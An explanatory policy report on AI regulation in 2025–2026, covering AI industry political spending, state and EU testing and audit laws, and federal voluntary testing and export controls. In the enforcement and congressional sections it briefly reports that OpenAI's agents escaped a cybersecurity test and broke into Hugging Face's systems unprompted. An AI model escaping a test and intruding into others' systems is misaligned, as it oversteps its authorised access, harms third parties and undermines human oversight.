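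Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Its non-profit arm said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million in February, and Dario Amodei later gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. This condition has limited effect because a gift that pays for a group's other work lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

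Meta put more than $65 million into at least four super PACs of its own, according to the newsletter The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. Two Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance in June with support from union members and AI safety researchers who care about AI regulation, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. In July it had nearly $400,000, little more than a hundredth of Leading the Future's $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

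Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent more than that supporting him. Sataua puts the total for the contest higher, at about $23 million, and Rogelberg puts it at $27 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

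The race was a poor test of AI money, although people on both sides treated it as one. Public First outspent Leading the Future by roughly two to one, so the industry did not beat Bores by outspending his supporters. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). Leading the Future spent $8 million and still got a congressional candidate who favoured the law it disliked. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the AI companies on election night.

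Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said he would welcome another such fight because this one had made voters notice AI safety. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group called Chamber of Progress, answered in an article posted by Encode, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Kovacevich also thought the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million of attack ads might decide not to write the next RAISE Act, even if the ads had changed no votes.

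### The November results

Leading the Future became much less active after the summer. Sataua reports that by 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in the bank. Sledge calculated that just 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI was.

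Many reports of the election results combined AI with cryptocurrency. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $250 million from the two industries and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But crypto groups supplied about $170 million of that, including $64 million in one Ohio Senate race, while AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. The table shows only AI money in seven of the closer races, based on Sataua's and White's figures.

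| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network and a group promoting data centres: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
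| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican). Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

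Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its own side did only a little better in these seven races, winning two of four while Leading the Future's side won one of four. Party explains the results better than AI policy does, because a Democrat won every race in the table that had a Democratic candidate.

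White reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the industry did not accept that it had lost. But not everyone in the industry was satisfied with its political spending. Stan notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in the primaries, 25 had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. That record is impressive, but a group can get a high win rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance, it can expect about 44 wins out of 50, or 88%, even if its money has no effect.

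### Has the public become a voting bloc?

Most Americans say they want AI rules. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question included a downside of rules, which many polls on regulation leave out, but it did not mention testing or cover whether people would change their vote over the issue.

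Few people seem to consider AI a top concern when surveys make them rank issues. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and Rogelberg reports that AI had risen in importance more than any other but still ranked 29th. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters at the November election. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

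Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, have influenced voters much more. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that large majorities opposed building them in their own community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

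*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two campaigners, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in choosing whom to elect to Congress. This result and the Associated Press survey can both be right despite their apparent contradiction, because a voter can call a dozen issues "key" but can name only one as the most important. Asking whether an issue is key therefore makes it look more powerful than asking which issue matters most.

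Wilson's scheme helps to explain why data centres mobilised people and testing did not. People living near a proposed data centre expect higher electricity bills and can vote directly on the project. Like the Houston drivers who queued for emissions tests, they know they are affected, whereas the people whom a better cyberattack test would protect do not know who they are. The campaigners in In These Times, who had knocked on hundreds of thousands of doors, heard mostly about electricity bills, jobs and surveillance.

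Anger about data centres could still help a testing law by making legislators less afraid of voting against AI companies. It could also hurt one, because legislators who have voted to restrict data centres can tell constituents they stood up to the industry, and then not require testing. The midterms produced a vote against data centres, but there is little sign yet of voters backing testing.

### What can the evidence show about money's influence?

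Election results cannot show whether political spending by AI groups works, because the groups often choose to support likely winners. In the race for governor of Florida, Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, and Public First also ran advertisements for him. He might have held the same views without support from either group.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters and told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the supporters were campaign donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to attend as those in the other offices. The experiment shows that donating increases access to officials, but it does not show that this access changes how members vote.

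Companies also try to influence the agencies that write detailed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the theory that companies do this by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The study examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

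That is reassuring only about written comments. A company's most persuasive evidence may be internal data that it describes in a private meeting, which a count of citations would miss. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is mixed. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

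Deterrence would be the hardest effect to detect because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. Researchers could compare legislators who faced a credible threat of political spending by the AI industry with similar legislators who did not, and check who later sponsored testing bills. They would need a baseline of the legislators' positions from before August 2025, when Leading the Future started.

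## What happened to testing and audit duties in California, New York, Illinois and the EU?

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license the most powerful AI models, according to CSIS. By December 2026 no American state required a licence, and only Illinois required an outside audit. Legislators in California and New York removed audit requirements from their bills before the bills became law. The EU requires testing but lets developers do it themselves.

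### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some cheaper adaptations of them. In the version that reached the governor, a developer had to:

- write a safety protocol before training a model, and be able to shut the model down completely
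- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

Unlike the state laws that followed, SB 1047 would have required companies to hold back a dangerous model. A company that released a model after alarming test results could have broken the law, though it would not have needed an official's approval for the release. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

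OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models. Several of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also objected. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill.

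Wiener had weakened the bill shortly before Kwon wrote, accepting many of the changes Anthropic had requested in July. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and largely limited penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Under the earlier text, the state could have punished a company for careless testing before anyone got hurt. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Medicare officials had softened their hospital death rates in the 1980s to placate hospitals, with no more success.

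### The veto and the expert report

Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. His objection to the bill he vetoed applies at least as well to SB 53. The new law does address another of his complaints, that SB 1047 applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic tasks. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a technology trade association, attributes the veto to concerns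 that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. SB 53 requires much less of developers, which probably mattered more to Newsom than which models it covered.

His worry about the threshold was still reasonable. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic among the companies covered by the Illinois law, which uses the same threshold. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that three models were above it, and none was Anthropic's. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. An earlier version of SB 53 required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that requirement. The final law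 has the state's technology department review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a policy. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and testing of models by independent experts. It called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The approach is meant to help with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

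### SB 53 drops the outside auditor

SB 53 was meant to put the experts' recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower" than SB 1047. Wiener added a duty to hire outside auditors in July 2025, but legislators removed it before the final vote. Large developers now only have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model. SB 53 therefore relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say, although it protects whistleblowers and punishes false statements.

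The 37–0 Senate vote recorded in the committee's analysis took place in May 2025, before Wiener added either the safety frameworks or the audit, so it doesn't show that senators supported testing rules.

The maximum penalty also fell. SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

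Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but some opponents of the first bill were not satisfied. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, argued that AI proposals in California and New York would impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweighed their local benefits. They wanted Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses. Because they objected to states regulating the national market, a softer state bill could not have fully met their objection.

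### New York rewrites its law after the vote

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew millions of dollars from AI super PACs. The bill revived several parts of SB 1047. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to keep records that would let outsiders repeat their tests. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The initial version also required outside evaluation. CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition, and the signed text does not include it.

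In New York, a governor may agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Opponents of the RAISE Act therefore had six more months to press for changes after the legislature passed it. After negotiations, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

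The agreed amendments replaced most of the bill with wording close to California's. They removed the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and gained an office to oversee developers.

The RAISE Act also lacks the whistleblower protections that were in its initial version. CSIS calls their removal a missed opportunity, because such protections cost little and can give early warning of danger. They matter more in a law without audits, since employees may be the only people who can tell the state that a company isn't following its published framework.

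OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version of the RAISE Act while continuing to ask for a federal law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still put the act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list of state policies.

### A state testing centre with no right of access

New York has since begun funding its own testing. On 10 November 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will independently test frontier models (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Its researchers' questions include whether people can manipulate a model and whether it can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*).

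The centre is based at Binghamton University and will link more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (Staff Report, 2026) names Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University as interim directors. The scientists can use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project backed by the state and private donors. Hochul argued that too much was at stake for the state to rely on what AI companies say about themselves.

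New York law does not require companies to give the centre anything to test. The centre's scientists can study models that are on sale, and other versions if a developer agrees. They may find faults that a company missed or did not mention, but often only after the public has started using the model. They depend on developers' goodwill to evaluate models before deployment, as CAISI does.

The money is modest by the industry's standards. SUNY (2026), the state university system, announced $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state. The $55 million total is about what OpenAI was earning each day at the end of 2025, but it could pay for many studies the size of METR's study of Anthropic. Testing is also easier for a governor to add than an audit, because it needs no new vote to impose a duty on companies.

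### Why did the audit survive in Illinois?

The Illinois bill, SB 315, drew heavily on California's and New York's laws and added the yearly outside audit that both states had dropped. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

One likely reason the Illinois bill passed is that its biggest potential opponents supported it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the bill, according to the news aggregator Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source work. The two companies already had to publish frameworks in California and would soon have to in New York, so an audit was the main new burden. They also gained more uniform rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law stops local governments in Illinois from making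 their own AI rules, and that the three similar state laws now amount to a national standard in practice.

The audit is also milder than independent testing, because auditors will check each company against its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. The duty does not begin until 2028.

Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model may also have helped the Illinois bill, which legislators sent to the governor in June 2026. Anthropic had restricted the model's release in April, after it reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS says the episode greatly increased the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI, but nobody has shown that it changed votes in Illinois.

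*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws look "intentionally coordinated". Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (Dougherty, 2026). A developer could not easily avoid all three, so threats to leave carry less weight than they did when California was acting alone.

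### Europe lets developers test themselves

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring developers to evaluate such models with independent experts involved. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

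The final EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It does not require outsiders to take part. Parliament got a binding duty, while national governments kept the details in a voluntary code of practice.

The dispute over outside testers then moved to the code. Industry groups said that requiring outside testers went beyond the Act. Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The finished code of July 2025 requires outside evaluation, with exceptions. One exception covers models similar to an already safe model, and developers could often use it because many new models are modest updates of old ones.

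Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

In 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through a set of amendments called the digital omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the new dates. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them.

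Thousands of other businesses got a delay and the few large developers did not, which is the reverse of what Olson's theory suggests. The high-risk rules depended on technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished, so there was a strong argument for settling the standards first. The developers also had less to gain from a delay, because they had won most of what they wanted when governments agreed to in-house testing, and most of the largest had already signed the code.

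| | Duty proposed | Duty enacted | Main opponents | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047: test before release, hold back dangerous models, yearly outside audit | SB 53: publish a framework and test summaries, say how far outsiders were involved | SB 1047: OpenAI, Google, Meta. Both bills: Andreessen Horowitz | Both bills: AI safety groups. SB 53: Anthropic |
| New York | Outside evaluation in the initial version; a ban on deploying dangerous models | Publish a framework and test summaries, as in California | Andreessen Horowitz, technology trade groups | AI safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic for the signed version |
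| Illinois | Yearly outside audit | The same, from 2028 | Technology trade groups | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| EU | Parliament: evaluation involving independent experts | Evaluation, in-house if the developer prefers; outside evaluators under the voluntary code, with exceptions | France, Germany and Italy in 2023; Meta for the code | European Parliament, Bengio |

### First signs of compliance and enforcement

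Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers, test a model itself, order changes and have a model taken off the European market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum penalty for a repeated violation.

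The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team, but CSIS's figures suggest that only about 18 models were above the EU's threshold in May 2026. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half full-time staff, so 36 people could run about 14 such studies at once if they did nothing else. But studying a hostile company would take far more work, and METR examined only one kind of risk.

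Three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies in Europe, says that supervision had been very cooperative until then and that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

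Days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect. But the account is OpenAI's own description of its compliance, and the new powers are supposed to let officials check such descriptions.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the incident from a company blog post.

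American state officials might not have received a report either, since the break-in apparently hurt nobody and the state laws cover a loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The EU's code is broader and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Ziosi and colleagues write that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and expect incidents like this one to become more common.

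California's law, SB 53, has produced little public evidence so far, and the state's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows why a developer's lawyers might prefer vague promises and why an outside auditor would be useful.

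New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By November the office was preparing a website where developers could register.

Governments and AI companies also compete for the same few experts. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's expert group, has joined Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. The moves to companies make it harder for a state to build a team that can challenge what developers say, though they do not show that anyone's advice was biased.

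### Did the weaker laws become the limit?

Supporters of SB 53 hoped it would be a beginning, and Ziosi and colleagues say it should not be "the final chapter". In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against audits like those in Illinois, because an auditor checks a framework the developer can update.

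Some requirements have become stricter since California acted. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois required audits nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states kept passing AI laws despite Trump's order. SB 1047's most controversial idea, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, has also returned. In June 2026 CSIS found that none of the newer state bills included this requirement, but in September Hochul said New York could require an AI "kill switch".

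New requirements have mostly come from other states that copied California's law and added to it. California and New York have not restored the audits they removed. California's weaker law also helped opponents of New York's RAISE Act, because Hochul could replace most of the bill with California's wording and still say she had signed a safety law. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law.

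Michigan and New York could soon decide whether to go further. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would require outside evaluation, but it is at an early stage, and CSIS warns that legislators may remove the duty as California's did. Emily Wilson (2026) reported in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul promised to make AI a main subject of her next annual address to New York's legislature. Hochul made the promise while signing a ban on toys with AI chatbots, so her next proposals may focus more on children than on testing frontier models. The Illinois audits will not start until 2028, which gives Congress at least a year to override them before anyone can see how well they work.

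## Why has the United States reached voluntary testing but no federal mandate?

Congress could replace the state AI laws with a national one, but by early December 2026 it had not done so or required any developer to test a model. Even so, federal officials examine many frontier models before release, and in June 2026 they forced two off the market. They have relied on voluntary agreements, executive orders and export controls, which Congress created for other purposes.

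### Congress first tried to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill did not replace those laws with federal testing rules. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost.

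Supporters then tried to attach a similar ban to the yearly defence bill, and failed again. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the final law instead covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. That month President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws by decree, so Trump used federal funding as leverage. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) reports that the order tied broadband funding to states' willingness not to enforce "onerous" AI rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development.

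These attempts made later bargaining harder. Companies came to see preemption as the main thing to gain from any federal law, while many supporters of AI safety came to see it as a way to remove rules without replacing them.

### What CAISI's agreements cover

The United States came closest to a federal mandate in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

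Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and a year later three more developers had joined. Developers have reason to agree because government testers know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not, and the agreements leave release decisions to the companies.

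Turning these agreements into a legal requirement would take more staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that one proposed compulsory check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. If five developers each released four models a year, and each test took one team 30 days, CAISI would need at least two teams working continuously. The institute also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

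### One order shelved, another signed

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed the Trump administration's attitude toward AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. By May the White House had prepared an order for voluntary government review of new models, but Trump shelved it, reportedly after calls from industry figures.

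According to sources cited in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, opponents feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. One source said Trump "just hates regulation". If the calls decided the matter, a few people achieved by phone what super PACs were spending millions to achieve in elections. But the sources were unnamed, and Trump may not have needed much persuading if he already disliked regulation.

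The objectors' brief success ended on 2 June, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and then to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The order asked companies to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

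The order also ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a compulsory system would need such a benchmark, so the order laid the groundwork for that system.

In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticised the order for resting on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rule-making. When an American agency writes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, answer comments and defend the result in court. Officials can skip all three steps with a voluntary arrangement, though a company that needs export permits or government contracts may still find it hard to refuse.

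### Two models leave the market

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls normally keep weapons parts or advanced chips from going abroad, but American controls can also cover foreigners' access to technology inside the country. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, "chaotic". An online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, which helps explain why Americans lost access too. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

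According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group vetted by the government. It objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The same day, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations.

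*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system. No law requires a developer to get permission, but every developer now knows that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market almost overnight, so a cautious company will ask first, as if it needed a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made the same argument in June, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the opposite political side, says the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

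The comparison with licensing is imperfect, because a licensing law would give an applicant a published standard, a deadline and usually a right of appeal. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" run without the experts it needed. Companies that had resisted statutory testing as too burdensome then faced a power with fewer limits. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the episode as further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable system.

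### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration had not published its framework when Conner wrote in October, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it. Conner lists basic questions that outsiders cannot answer as a result, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

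Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the questions in a cyberattack benchmark could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But officials could publish the rules on coverage, deadlines and appeals without revealing the questions.

Without those rules, a smaller developer cannot tell whether its next model will need review, and rivals cannot tell whether officials treat them alike. Customers don't learn how a model scored. Hospitals and carmakers fought over results that the public could see, whereas the federal system works almost like an approval process but discloses very little. Members of Congress who want to put the system into law would also struggle to find out how well it has worked.

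### The House offers audits in exchange for preemption

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It paired compulsory audits of developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme. The bill would give companies one set of rules and safety advocates a federal mandate.

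Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the bipartisan draft bill. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

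The sponsors responded on 23 July by introducing the parts on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The new bill kept outside assessment and narrowed the preemption. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws, but based its heavier duties on how much a company had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. A threshold based on revenue, as in California, can miss a company that spends billions on a model before it has many customers.

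Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Companies wanted uniformity most from Congress, but it also made the bill hard to accept for people who trusted the states more.

### How the Hugging Face break-in changed the argument

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Supporters of regulation, who had until then argued mostly from forecasts and laboratory results, could now cite an actual attack on a company.

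Within days, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). It would also let the government order a shutdown or restrict a model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The shutdown requirement resembled the one in California's vetoed SB 1047.

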